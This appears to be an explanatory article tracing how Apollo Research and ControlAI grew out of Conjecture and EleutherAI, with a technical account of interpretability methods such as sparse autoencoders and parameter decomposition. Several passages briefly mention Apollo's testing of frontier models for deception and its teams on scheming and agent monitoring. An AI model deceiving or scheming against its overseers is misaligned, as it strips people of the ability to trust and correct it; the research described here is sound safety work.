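# Apollo Research and ControlAI: two organizations that grew out of Conjecture

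## What were EleutherAI and Conjecture, and what did they stand for?

Apollo Research and ControlAI work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Apollo tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, for signs that they deceive the people who build and use them. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Both grew out of Conjecture, a London company that set out in 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2023 some of Conjecture's researchers helped start Apollo, and Conjecture's head of strategy and governance started ControlAI. Conjecture itself grew out of EleutherAI, an open research collective. Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI and Conjecture, led Conjecture until 2026 and is now ControlAI's US director, according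 to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

### EleutherAI

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but did not release the model. Looking back on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) traced its start to a chat on someone else's Discord server, where Leahy made a remark about training very large models and someone replied "this but unironically". Leahy still had access to a generous supply of Google's AI chips from an earlier project, it was the height of the pandemic, and nobody involved expected to get very far. In July 2020 they opened their own server, LibreAI, which they soon renamed EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI names Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders.

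EleutherAI's members were volunteers, many of whom also had jobs or were studying for degrees. They worked in open chat channels, where anyone could watch the research and join in at every stage. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) present this in *EleutherAI* as a step beyond ordinary open science.

EleutherAI's first large product was the Pile, a collection of text for training language models. OpenAI had given few details of its own training data, so the volunteers spent months gathering theirs, and they published a paper about it on New Year's Day 2021. A day later they announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. CoreWeave would lend them the chips for a model on the scale of GPT-3 at no charge if they published the result.

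On 21 March 2021, EleutherAI released two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. It had considered them practice runs and left them on its hard drives for months, and the public interest surprised it. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion parameters and did about as well on standard tests as the GPT-3 version closest in size. On 9 February 2022, the group put the weights (the trained parameters) of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B online. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI described it as the largest language model then freely available to the public. It was still only about a ninth of the size of GPT-3, and by the end of 2022 it had fallen to a three-way tie for sixth largest among publicly available models.

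EleutherAI's own accounts differ on how much a concern for safety drove its work. In 2021 the members called safety research a primary motive from the beginning. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, written after the founders left, says that many core members thought alignment was important, but that it had a single discussion channel while they worked on other things. The later account is probably more accurate for 2020, since nearly everything the group produced in its first year was data, code or models, and its first contribution to the alignment literature was a forum post. Interest in alignment did grow, through reading groups and more discussion channels, and all three founders eventually left to research it full time, Leahy and Black at Conjecture and Gao at OpenAI.

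Their departure nearly ended the collective. After GPT-NeoX-20B, the remaining members worked mostly on projects that other groups ran, and sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Stella Biderman, another leading member, spent the summer of 2022 planning its revival. EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 and now has 15 staff, who still do most of their work on the public Discord server.

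### Conjecture

Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in March 2022 with five early employees. One reason for starting a company, according to EleutherAI's second retrospective, was that volunteers won't do boring work unless somebody pays them. The founders also wanted to be able to hold back results that might do harm, which is difficult in an open community.

Conjecture (2022) announced its launch on 8 April. Its backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-creator of the Tezos blockchain; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The founders chose to make Conjecture a for-profit company with products to sell because they expected this to bring in money quickly.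 They also argued that appealing to many investors would let them pick those who supported the mission. Replying to readers of the announcement, Leahy wrote that the founders kept control through a supermajority of the voting shares, and that Leahy held the only board seat and would have three votes if the board expanded.

The company expected existing machine learning methods to soon produce the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of what human minds can do. It therefore focused on aligning the kind of system those methods produce, and began with three lines of work.

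One of Conjecture's proposals was to treat a language model like GPT-3 as a simulator, a system that imitates whatever process might have produced the text so far, rather than as an agent with goals of its own. On this view, the characters in its output are products of the imitation, and questions about what "the model" wants may be badly posed.

Another was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. The company wanted methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. Its examples included finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there, and training a language model to write labels for a network's neurons.

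The remaining line of research was the history and philosophy of alignment. Researchers would map the rival approaches, translate between them and look for ideas the field had dropped too early. Conjecture also planned an incubator, later named Refine, for people who wanted to develop their own research programs.

Governance does not appear on the list, although ControlAI's founder later held the governance post. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), published that November, explains why. The founders had built the company for technical work and had been "initially dismissive" of the idea that the people developing AI could coordinate. They changed their minds during the year because other alignment laboratories were keener to cooperate than they had expected, and many machine-learning researchers had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment. Coordination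 at this stage meant workshops, public debates and long conversations among specialists, and the retrospective contains no plan to approach lawmakers or voters.

The document is remarkably harsh about Conjecture's own work, even though the company was trying to fill more than nine positions. Conjecture judged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. The interpretability team had proposed a new basic unit for describing what happens inside a network, but the company rated its practical use so far as negligible because it did not yet let anyone do anything new. The essay on simulators had been popular with newcomers but had not helped experienced researchers, who already had their own intuitions. Refine had given its five participants a good education in the field but had not produced the radically new research programs it was meant to, and Conjecture did not plan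 another round. The company was more positive about its support for other people's training programs in London.

Conjecture was judging eight months of work against the whole problem of alignment, a standard that hardly any research group could have met, so its verdict does not prove that the research was poor. The verdict does help explain why the company next looked for a single plan that might solve a large part of the problem at once.

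### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (25 February 2023) set out the company's new main direction, which was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Conjecture thought boundable systems would be much easier to build than aligned AGIs, and would be a useful step towards them.

"Bounded" refers to what a system can do. Developers who train a large neural network in the usual way cannot reliably predict, from theory or past experience, which abilities it will have. Users of GPT-3 were still discovering new ones long after its release. Developers therefore cannot tell when the next, larger model will pass from harmless to dangerous. The builders of a bounded system would understand it well enough to know its limits beforehand and keep them within the human range.

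The human range matters because people have long experience of it. Laws, workplaces and scientific institutions all depend on the parties involved having roughly human abilities. Conjecture claimed only that the failures of human minds are familiar and usually containable, not that human minds are safe by nature. Its test was to replace the people in any arrangement that relies on them with cognitive emulations. The arrangement should go on working much as before, and if it doesn't, the builders have made something other than cognitive emulations.

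Conjecture planned to keep systems inside that range by making them reason like humans. It wanted systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They had to match the logic of human thinking, but not copy the brain neuron by neuron. The underlying machinery could be a neural network or ordinary program code, provided that nothing unaccounted for went on in the background. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. Some of it would be unavoidable, so the builders were to use as little as possible and record where it was. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must explicitly mark any code that gives up the language's usual guarantees about memory.

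The proposal also relies on people being easy to redirect. A worker can take on many kinds of task for pay, and Conjecture expected a system with human-like thinking to be just as adaptable. It also expected that the system's builders could leave out most human emotions and desires. It gave no experimental evidence for this.

Interpretability researchers start with a finished network that nobody designed in detail and work backwards to what it computes. Cognitive Emulation would instead build systems from simpler parts whose workings the builders already know. The two approaches are compatible, since someone would still have to examine whatever Magic remained. But interpretability researchers can study models that other companies have trained, while Cognitive Emulation requires building new ones.

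Conjecture conceded that its route to AGI would be slower, and its own comparison with chess suggests how much slower it might be. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, took a great deal of custom human work, while AlphaZero, which taught itself by playing, is simpler in design and far stronger. If the same holds for intelligence in general, a company that builds from understandable parts will fall behind companies that don't, and a safe system that arrives second may protect no one. Conjecture answered that bounded systems didn't need to win every contest, but did need to be good enough to speed up alignment research before anyone deployed an AGI. It also granted that a careless or malicious user could still do harm with a bounded system.

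Conjecture withheld most technical details, saying that its rivals were racing to build the most powerful AI they could, so outsiders could judge only the aim of its plan. Readers of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the plan was encouraging. One wrote that a small group does most good by making things others can use, as Conjecture had with its interpretability and simulator research, and that the new plan would matter only if the company succeeded extraordinarily well. Another welcomed the proposal because it was unlike all the others in a field with so few answers. A later summary on the company's website, also titled *Cognitive Emulation*, describes a more practical plan to train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly, automate real office work, and move on to harder problems from there.

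Conjecture worked on the assumption that AGI would arrive soon. Conjecture (2023) surveyed its staff in April of that year and received 23 replies. The median respondent gave a 70% chance that humans would die out or permanently lose power because they failed to control advanced AI. Including deliberate misuse raised the median to 80%. Of the 18 who gave a date for AGI, most chose either 2030 or 2035. The survey is a clear record of what employees believed, but their answers are guesses from a small group who had chosen to work on the problem. The questions about extinction set no time limit, and the form showed a public forecast of 2031 beside the AGI question, which probably drew answers towards that date.

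### Six commitments

EleutherAI and Conjecture had six commitments between them that are relevant to the organizations that followed. A commitment here means a belief or working rule that a group stated and acted on.

1. EleutherAI stood for open release. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that important safety research requires access to large models, though the group would have kept back a model of truly unprecedented size.
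2. Both groups believed in hands-on work with large models. Conjecture meant to train and study state-of-the-art systems with the skills its staff had learned at EleutherAI, but without advancing the frontier of what AI can do.
3. Conjecture treated interpretability as a route to safety. In its founding announcement Conjecture expected the work to yield tools for applying alignment proposals to real networks.
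4. Conjecture combined short timelines with a high estimate of the risk of extinction. Nobody who answered the Conjecture survey put that risk below 10%.
5. Conjecture withheld risky results. Under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, staff classed every project as secret, private or public, and any new project that might conceivably help others build more capable AI was to start as secret.
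6. Conjecture relied on commercial funding for safety work. By November 2022 Conjecture had concluded that donors to alignment research could not pay for its plans, and that it should have built products and courted venture capital sooner.

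## Who left Conjecture, and how far is each group its offshoot?

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 essay by two anonymous members of the AI safety community, used LinkedIn to count at least 22 employees at Conjecture in its second year, most of whom had joined during 2022. It estimated that a third of the staff worked on products such as Verbalize, which transcribes speech. The two researchers who wrote the essay on simulators under the shared name janus had already left in late 2022. According to *Critiques*, many of the interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, left when the company dropped interpretability for Cognitive Emulation. It dates that change to November 2022, three months before Conjecture published the plan.

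The essay is hostile to Conjecture (it advises readers not to work there), and some of its charges rest on sources that nobody can check. But it is probably reliable on the departures, because the critics showed Conjecture a draft before publishing, and a company can easily correct a mistake about who works for it.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research announced its launch on 30 May 2023. In the announcement, it named eight starting members and their roles but did not give their previous employers or mention Conjecture. At least three of the eight had done interpretability research at Conjecture.

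Sharkey became Apollo's vice-president and led its research and strategy. His profile at MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, lists him as a former research engineer at Conjecture and a co-founder of Apollo (*Lee Sharkey*). At Conjecture he studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons have mixed meanings. He tried to separate the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite another network's activity as a few active features out of many.

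Beren Millidge came to Conjecture after a research post at Oxford. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), he mentions getting into interpretability at Conjecture and helping to start the boom in sparse autoencoders. He left Apollo soon after joining, and Apollo amended its announcement to say that he had "left on good terms to pursue a different opportunity".

Dan Braun, Apollo's lead engineer, wrote a report on sparse autoencoders with Sharkey and Millidge at Conjecture in December 2022. Apollo said it could start with an unusually large team because many of its members had worked together before, as these three had.

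Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, came from outside Conjecture. He had been a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen and had worked for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. A 2023 profile in Prospect magazine describes his move from Nuremberg to the UK to work on AI safety and does not mention Conjecture.

The other four were Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, and the research scientists Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer. Neither the announcement nor Apollo's current team page gives anyone's past employers, so some of these four may also have worked at Conjecture, and three out of eight is a minimum.

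Apollo's first research plan was similarly mixed. Apollo would try a new interpretability method and continue "an existing approach to attack the problem of superposition", almost certainly the work on sparse autoencoders that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had begun at Conjecture. It would also test how models behave, by breaking deception down into simpler abilities and measuring each one. Nothing in Conjecture's published research plans resembled this. To explain what set it apart, Apollo compared itself with ARC Evals, which also tested models for dangerous abilities, and described its own approach as narrower and deeper.

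Apollo's founders also went outside Conjecture for a fiscal sponsor. Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, handled the new group's money and gave it legal standing until Apollo could set up its own organization. Conjecture was then doing the same for two training programs in London, MATS and ARENA, so it could presumably have sponsored Apollo as well. Apollo did not name the donors behind its starting funds, and estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Conjecture relied on investors, whereas Apollo wrote that it would ideally run entirely on philanthropic or public money.

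Few of the people who came to Apollo from Conjecture were still there by late 2026. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page shows eight people and links to the rest. Three of the eight, Hobbhahn, Akin and Scheurer, were on the starting team. Sharkey is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, and Braun and Bushnaq moved there too. The three founders known to have worked at Conjecture have all left Apollo, Millidge long ago. A founder from Conjecture would remain only if one of the others turned out to have worked there too.

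### ControlAI

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, was part of Conjecture's management. Miotti joined as head of strategy and governance in June 2022, three months after the company's founding, according to The Org's *Andrea Miotti*, an entry in an online staff directory. Such directories are often wrong about details, but ITIF's *Andrea Miotti*, a speaker's page from a Washington think tank, is better evidence that Miotti was in management. It gives the post as head of AI policy and governance at Conjecture and lists a September 2022 discussion about whether the EU should regulate general-purpose AI.

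Miotti, ControlAI's founder, gained his political experience before he joined Conjecture. The directory lists nine months as a technology policy consultant in Brussels and, before that, two years as an editor covering economics and Asian politics. ControlAI may have learned about the dangers of AI from Conjecture, but Conjecture had little to teach about campaigning, since in November 2022 it still had no plan for approaching lawmakers or voters.

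ControlAI began in 2023, and its *About Us* page names Miotti as founder and chief executive. A profile on its website, *Gabriel Alfour*, credits Alfour, one of Conjecture's founders, with having "helped Andrea Miotti found ControlAI", but doesn't explain how. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as an adviser to ControlAI while giving listeners his Conjecture email address, so he seems to have been involved with both at once. Alfour's posts on the AI Alignment Forum also include a statement of ControlAI's strategy.

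Sources disagree about Connor Leahy's part in founding ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, an entry in an online database, lists him as "Co-Founder & Advisor" from November 2023. An AI model checked the entry in April 2026 and gave it 95% confidence, but it compared the entry with only one text, so the figure isn't evidence that the text itself was right. ControlAI's profile of Leahy credits him with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture but doesn't mention him founding ControlAI. Other accounts of his career describe him as an adviser to ControlAI until 2026.

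The evidence better supports describing Leahy as an "adviser". ControlAI acknowledged that Alfour helped found it, and it's hard to see why it wouldn't credit Leahy, who is much better known, if he had also helped.

Leahy was nevertheless close to ControlAI from the start. In 2026 a forum critic accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and "strategic conflation" when discussing extinction risk, and Miotti replied with a list of times "us" had spoken about it in public. The earliest were Leahy's address to members of the House of Lords in September 2023 and a debate at the Cambridge Union the next month, when Leahy was still running Conjecture. Miotti was defending ControlAI's record and had a reason to count generously, but the list still suggests that ControlAI's founder saw little difference between Leahy's campaigning and the group's own.

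The leaders of the two organizations kept working together. In October 2024 Leahy, Alfour and Miotti, with Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi, published *The Compendium*, a long explanation of why they expected the race to build AGI to end in catastrophe. Shimi had run Conjecture's Refine incubator in 2022. By mid-2023 he had moved on to other projects, and ControlAI later listed him as a policy researcher. In December 2025 Leahy and Alfour testified together about extinction risk before a Canadian House of Commons committee.

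In March 2026, Leahy stepped down as head of Conjecture and became US director of ControlAI, whose chief executive used to work for him. According to Miotti, Leahy moved to Washington, DC, and he now leads what ControlAI describes as a non-partisan effort to brief members of Congress.

### What is left of Conjecture

Leahy announced the move in a retrospective on Conjecture, writing that the project was drawing to a close. But in June 2026 the company's *Our Story* page still described "a dedicated team of researchers and engineers" building language models and, on top of them, Cognitive Emulation. The newest article on the page was a December 2024 plan for "cognitive software".

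The retrospective is a better guide than the company's website, since Leahy knew the state of the company and businesses that are winding down often neglect their websites. It is less clear whether Conjecture has been dissolved or has only stopped operating. Both groups that came out of it have remained active since it stopped.

### Four tests of descent

Apollo and ControlAI are both offshoots of Conjecture in the loosest sense, which is that people from Conjecture started them. That definition is too broad, because organizations that recruit from the same place can have nearly opposite aims. Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's Discord server, according to Conjecture's critics. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said in 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people who worked on making AI more capable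 going to Stability and those who worked on alignment going to Conjecture. Stability released most of its models to the public, while Conjecture kept its riskier results secret.

It therefore makes sense to test for more than shared staff. The test of people is how many of a group's founders came from Conjecture and how senior they were. The test of ideas is which research projects or beliefs they brought with them. The test of money is whether Conjecture paid for the new group. The test of legal and leadership ties is whether Conjecture owned or housed the group, and whether the same people had a say in running both.

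Conjecture's own descent from EleutherAI is a clear case to compare against, though even it doesn't pass every test. The company describes itself as "born out of EleutherAI". Two of its three founders had also founded EleutherAI, and the third, Alfour, met Leahy there. Leahy also sat on the board of the non-profit that EleutherAI became. But Conjecture's money came from outside investors, and within months the company had replaced EleutherAI's habit of open release with a policy of secrecy.

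| Test | Apollo Research | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | At least three of eight starting members, including the vice-president; the chief executive came from elsewhere | The founder and chief executive, with help from one of Conjecture's founders |
| Ideas | Continued Conjecture's work on superposition; added tests for deception | Shared its fear of extinction from AI; continued none of its research |
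| Money | Unnamed donors | Early funders unclear |
| Legal and leadership ties | Housed by Rethink Priorities; no known overlap in leadership | Separate non-profit; Alfour and Leahy advised it while at Conjecture, and Leahy later joined its staff |

ControlAI looks more like an offshoot of Conjecture than Apollo does, mainly because of its leadership. A senior Conjecture manager founded it, two of Conjecture's three founders advised it, and one of those two now runs its American work. Apollo has no comparable tie. ControlAI is legally separate from Conjecture, however. In the UK it is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, so Conjecture cannot own a stake in it. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby for legislation.

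The comparison is closer on ideas. Sharkey and his colleagues took a research project with them from Conjecture and continued it at Apollo. ControlAI shares Conjecture's belief that AI could soon wipe out humanity, but so do plenty of people who never worked at Conjecture. ControlAI has a more specific link to the politics of Conjecture's leaders. In March 2023, before ControlAI existed, Leahy signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

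The available evidence on funding doesn't show whether Apollo or ControlAI is more closely tied to Conjecture. Apollo did not say who first funded it, and ControlAI describes its legal form but not its early donors. If Conjecture paid for any of ControlAI's first campaigns, the tie between those two would be even closer.

Apollo was a new organization that hired, or was co-founded by, part of Conjecture's interpretability team. It combined these researchers with outsiders, but "merger" would suggest two existing organizations, and there is no sign that Hobbhahn and the other outsiders had one. "Spin-off" would be less accurate still, since Conjecture did not house Apollo and Apollo's chief executive had never worked at Conjecture.

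The ranking also depends on the date. In the summer of 2023, Apollo had the better claim to be Conjecture's offshoot on two of the four tests. It had several former Conjecture researchers and one of Conjecture's main lines of research, while ControlAI was a campaign with a single founder and some influential friends. Since then, those researchers have left Apollo, and Conjecture's chief executive has joined ControlAI.

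## What became of Conjecture's interpretability research?

Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun have pursued the same research problem at Conjecture, Apollo Research and Goodfire. They want to split a neural network into parts that each do one job a person can understand. Many individual neurons can't serve as those parts because they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), written at Conjecture, gives examples. One neuron in an image classifier responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

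### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across several neurons.

Researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in 2022 with a toy model that squeezes its inputs through too few neurons and then tries to restore them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the model as:

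x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ is the model's reconstruction of that list. W holds the weights that map the features to the neurons, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, which maps them back, and b is a fixed adjustment. ReLU turns every negative number into zero.

Take three features, two neurons and b = 0. Two neurons give the model a flat plane to work in, with room for only two directions at right angles. It can still fit three features by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart:

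- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron reacts to all three features and the second reacts to B and C, so neither represents a single feature. If only A is present, at strength 1, the neurons take the values (1, 0). To read the features back, the model measures how far this activity points along each feature's direction, and gets 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, which recovers the original feature values exactly.

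Superposition fails when features occur together. If A and B are both present, each registers at 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel, both neurons are at zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Most features of text are probably sparse, since a sentence about tax law is rarely also about volleyball. But superposition also means that someone checking a model for deception can't expect to find one neuron that stands for it.

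### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues doubted that directions were the right parts either. They gave an image classifier a picture of a cougar and turned up the activity in one layer without changing its direction. The classifier's label changed from "cougar" to "cheetah", which shouldn't have happened if direction alone carried the meaning.

The reason is that ReLU neurons switch on and off. Each neuron divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, and is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other. Two neurons can cut a plane into four regions, and the neurons of a real network cut its much larger space into an enormous number of many-sided regions called polytopes. Inside each polytope the same neurons are on, so the network multiplies its input by a fixed table of numbers and adds a constant. Turning up the activity in a layer can push it across a boundary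 into a polytope where the network does a different calculation.

This description is exact for a network built from ReLU neurons. Black and colleagues also found evidence that the boundaries are meaningful, because they were denser between inputs of different kinds. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they admitted that polytopes were much harder to reason about than directions. Conjecture rated the practical use of this proposed new unit as negligible in November 2022, and the team went back to directions in its next project.

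### Sparse autoencoders

In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The task is to recover the individual features when a network has mixed many of them into few neurons.

A sparse autoencoder reads the activity a of one layer in another network. It first turns a into a long list of feature strengths, f, most of which should be zero. It then rebuilds the activity by adding up one learned direction for each feature, scaled by that feature's strength. If â is the rebuilt activity, training minimizes:

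loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Without this sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activity from small amounts of every feature. In the example above, an ideal sparse autoencoder would convert the neuron values (1, 0) to "feature A, strength 1".

The three researchers tested this on artificial data built from feature directions they had chosen themselves, twice as many as there were dimensions. They added a few directions together at a time to imitate neural activity. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder received only the sums, yet the directions it learned closely matched the chosen ones, which slightly surprised the team. The method worked over almost a tenfold range of λ, and with up to eight times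 as many learned directions as features.

They also found that when λ was too low, the autoencoder rebuilt the data well from the wrong features, so a small reconstruction error doesn't show that it has found the right ones. Nobody knows the right features of a real network, so the team looked for indirect signs of success. One was agreement between autoencoders of different sizes, since there are many wrong sets of features and only one right set. On a small six-layer language model, autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found anything real. In January and February 2023 they tried again with a far smaller model. The results, which they presented in the slides *Minor sparse coding update*, looked much more like those from the invented data.

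The method spread quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) applied it to language models. Sharkey supervised the work, and EleutherAI lists the paper among its own. Anthropic used the same approach that year in *Towards Monosemanticity*, whose first author, Trenton Bricken, had commented on Conjecture's draft.

Sharkey later guessed that the interim report had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. This modest estimate is probably fair, since others were already working on the problem. Sharkey also thought the result partly vindicated Conjecture's habit at the time of publishing rough findings fast, which its secrecy rules evidently allowed.

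Sharkey also had regrets about the report. It had offered "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model only 256 dimensions wide held more than 100,000 features, and had warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them. Sharkey wrote that too many readers took the feature count seriously.

### Apollo's two attempts to find the features that matter

By then Sharkey had a list of faults in the method itself. One was that the sparsity penalty makes autoencoders underestimate feature activations. A reader of the review illustrated this with an autoencoder that has one feature and must reproduce the number 2, with a loss equal to the squared error plus the size of its guess. A guess of 2 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2. A guess of 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, the lowest possible loss, so training moves the autoencoder toward 1.5 instead of 2.

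A more basic fault is that a sparse autoencoder describes all the activity in a layer, including activity that makes no difference to what the network does next. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the training target to fix this. They took the autoencoder's reconstruction, put it into the network in place of the original activity, and let the network finish its calculation. They then penalized the autoencoder for any change in the network's predictions:

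loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

Here y is the network's normal prediction, ŷ is its prediction from the rebuilt activity, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. φ has the same role as λ did before. The original network's parameters stay fixed throughout.

With the new loss, the autoencoder might find features that produce the right prediction by a route the network doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version that also had to keep the activity in later layers close to normal. The table compares three autoencoders from one layer of GPT-2 Small that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts.

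| Training target | Features active at once, on average | Features used in total | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activity | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the output and later activity | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard autoencoder needed about two and a half times as many active features as the one trained only on output. The new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but Braun and colleagues gave the standard method a larger dictionary and twice the data, and neither helped noticeably. The gain therefore seems to come from the training target, and much of what ordinary sparse autoencoders learn is probably of little use to the network.

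Another Apollo team questioned whether superposition was the problem. A network might have no more features than dimensions, but store them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on that assumption. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote the paper.

Their method describes each layer with a new set of directions. It first discards directions along which the layer's activity hardly varies. It then calculates how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer, discards those with no effect, and aligns the rest so that each should influence as few directions in the next layer as possible. The result is a map of the network, with features as points and their influence on each other as lines.

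The team compared this with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. Their method did better on a small network that adds numbers and on one that sorts images into ten classes. On GPT-2 Small and an even smaller language model, the features were no easier to interpret and their connections remained dense. The team concluded that the method in its current form could not be applied to large language models. This failure would be expected if the models use superposition, since a method that allows only two directions for two neurons cannot recover three features. But the method could have failed for other reasons, so the result is only weak evidence of superposition.

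### Splitting the weights

Both Apollo methods still described a network's activity, which is what the network produces on the way to an answer. A list of the features in one layer and the features in the next doesn't explain how the network got from one to the other. During 2024, Apollo's interpretability team began trying to take apart the weights, which produce the activity, instead. Sharkey told Daniel Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that this work combined his own concerns about sparse autoencoders with Bushnaq's ideas about a possible foundation for decomposing networks.

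Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which Braun and colleagues published at Apollo in January 2025, treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for components that add up to it. Infinitely many sets of components add up to the same list, so the method imposes three requirements.

1. Faithfulness: the components must sum to the original weights.
2. Minimality: the network should need as few components as possible for any given input.
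3. Simplicity: each component should contain as little machinery as possible.

The toy model from earlier shows what a good answer looks like. Its weights W form a table with two rows, one per neuron, and three columns, one per feature:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The method should split this into three tables, each with a different column filled in and zeros everywhere else. The tables add up to W. If only feature A is present, the first table alone gives the right output. Each table is as simple as possible because it does only one thing to its input.

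Sharkey gave Filan an example of how leaving out a requirement allows bad answers. A single component that contains the whole network is perfectly faithful, and it is also minimal, since the network never needs more than one component. But it explains nothing, and only the simplicity requirement rules it out.

In training, the method runs the network on an input and estimates how much each component contributed to the output. It keeps the few that contributed most, runs the network again with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original. It also penalizes components if they don't sum to the original weights or if they have a high rank, which is the number of independent directions a table of weights can act on.

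Braun and colleagues tried the method on three toy networks whose workings they already knew. One was the model of superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method found the known mechanisms in all three with small errors. However, it required a lot of computation because every component was as large as the network itself, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

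Filan asked whether a real network has one true decomposition for such a method to find. Sharkey was undecided. He could say what the right answer was for a toy network he had designed, but he suggested that even there, people may prefer that answer only because it is the shortest and simplest. If so, researchers choose a decomposition because it is useful, and may never be able to prove it is correct.

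### The move to Goodfire

Apollo was planning to expand this research at the end of 2024. It argued in its *18-month update* (2024) that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the frontier AI companies, and that an organization outside those companies should improve and criticize the methods. Apollo wanted to be that organization and was looking for a large funder. A philanthropic donor had also commissioned Apollo to design a program to support the whole field.

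*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI.

Sharkey had left for Goodfire by June 2025, when Filan's interview appeared. That August, in the episode *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* of The Cognitive Revolution, he told podcast host Nathan Labenz why he, Braun and Bushnaq had moved. Apollo had decided to "double down on the evals side of things", its tests of how models behave, which left the interpretability team "a bit in the lurch". Sharkey said everyone agreed it was the right step. Goodfire was a natural place to go because he had introduced two of its founders to each other and admired the team.

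Labenz suggested that money had helped, since Goodfire had just raised $50 million and could buy far more computing power than a group that relied on donations. "A 100%," Sharkey replied. Money probably did matter, as Apollo had complained in December that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time and that its salaries were uncompetitive. Sharkey didn't mention the large funder that Apollo had hoped to find, so it isn't clear whether Apollo gave up interpretability because nobody would fund it or because it preferred to focus on evaluations. He may also have left out any disagreements, since he was a co-founder who still supported Apollo and was "somewhat involved" in it.

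Apollo has almost certainly stopped pursuing interpretability as a separate line of work. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for research on scheming, for monitoring AI agents and for governance, but none for interpretability. The research began at a company with investors, spent two years at a group funded largely by donors, and is now at a company with investors again.

### From toy networks to a language model

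Goodfire knew of this research before the team arrived. It had used sparse autoencoders to build tools for examining and steering Meta's Llama 3 model, and had cited Conjecture's interim report as a source for the technique.

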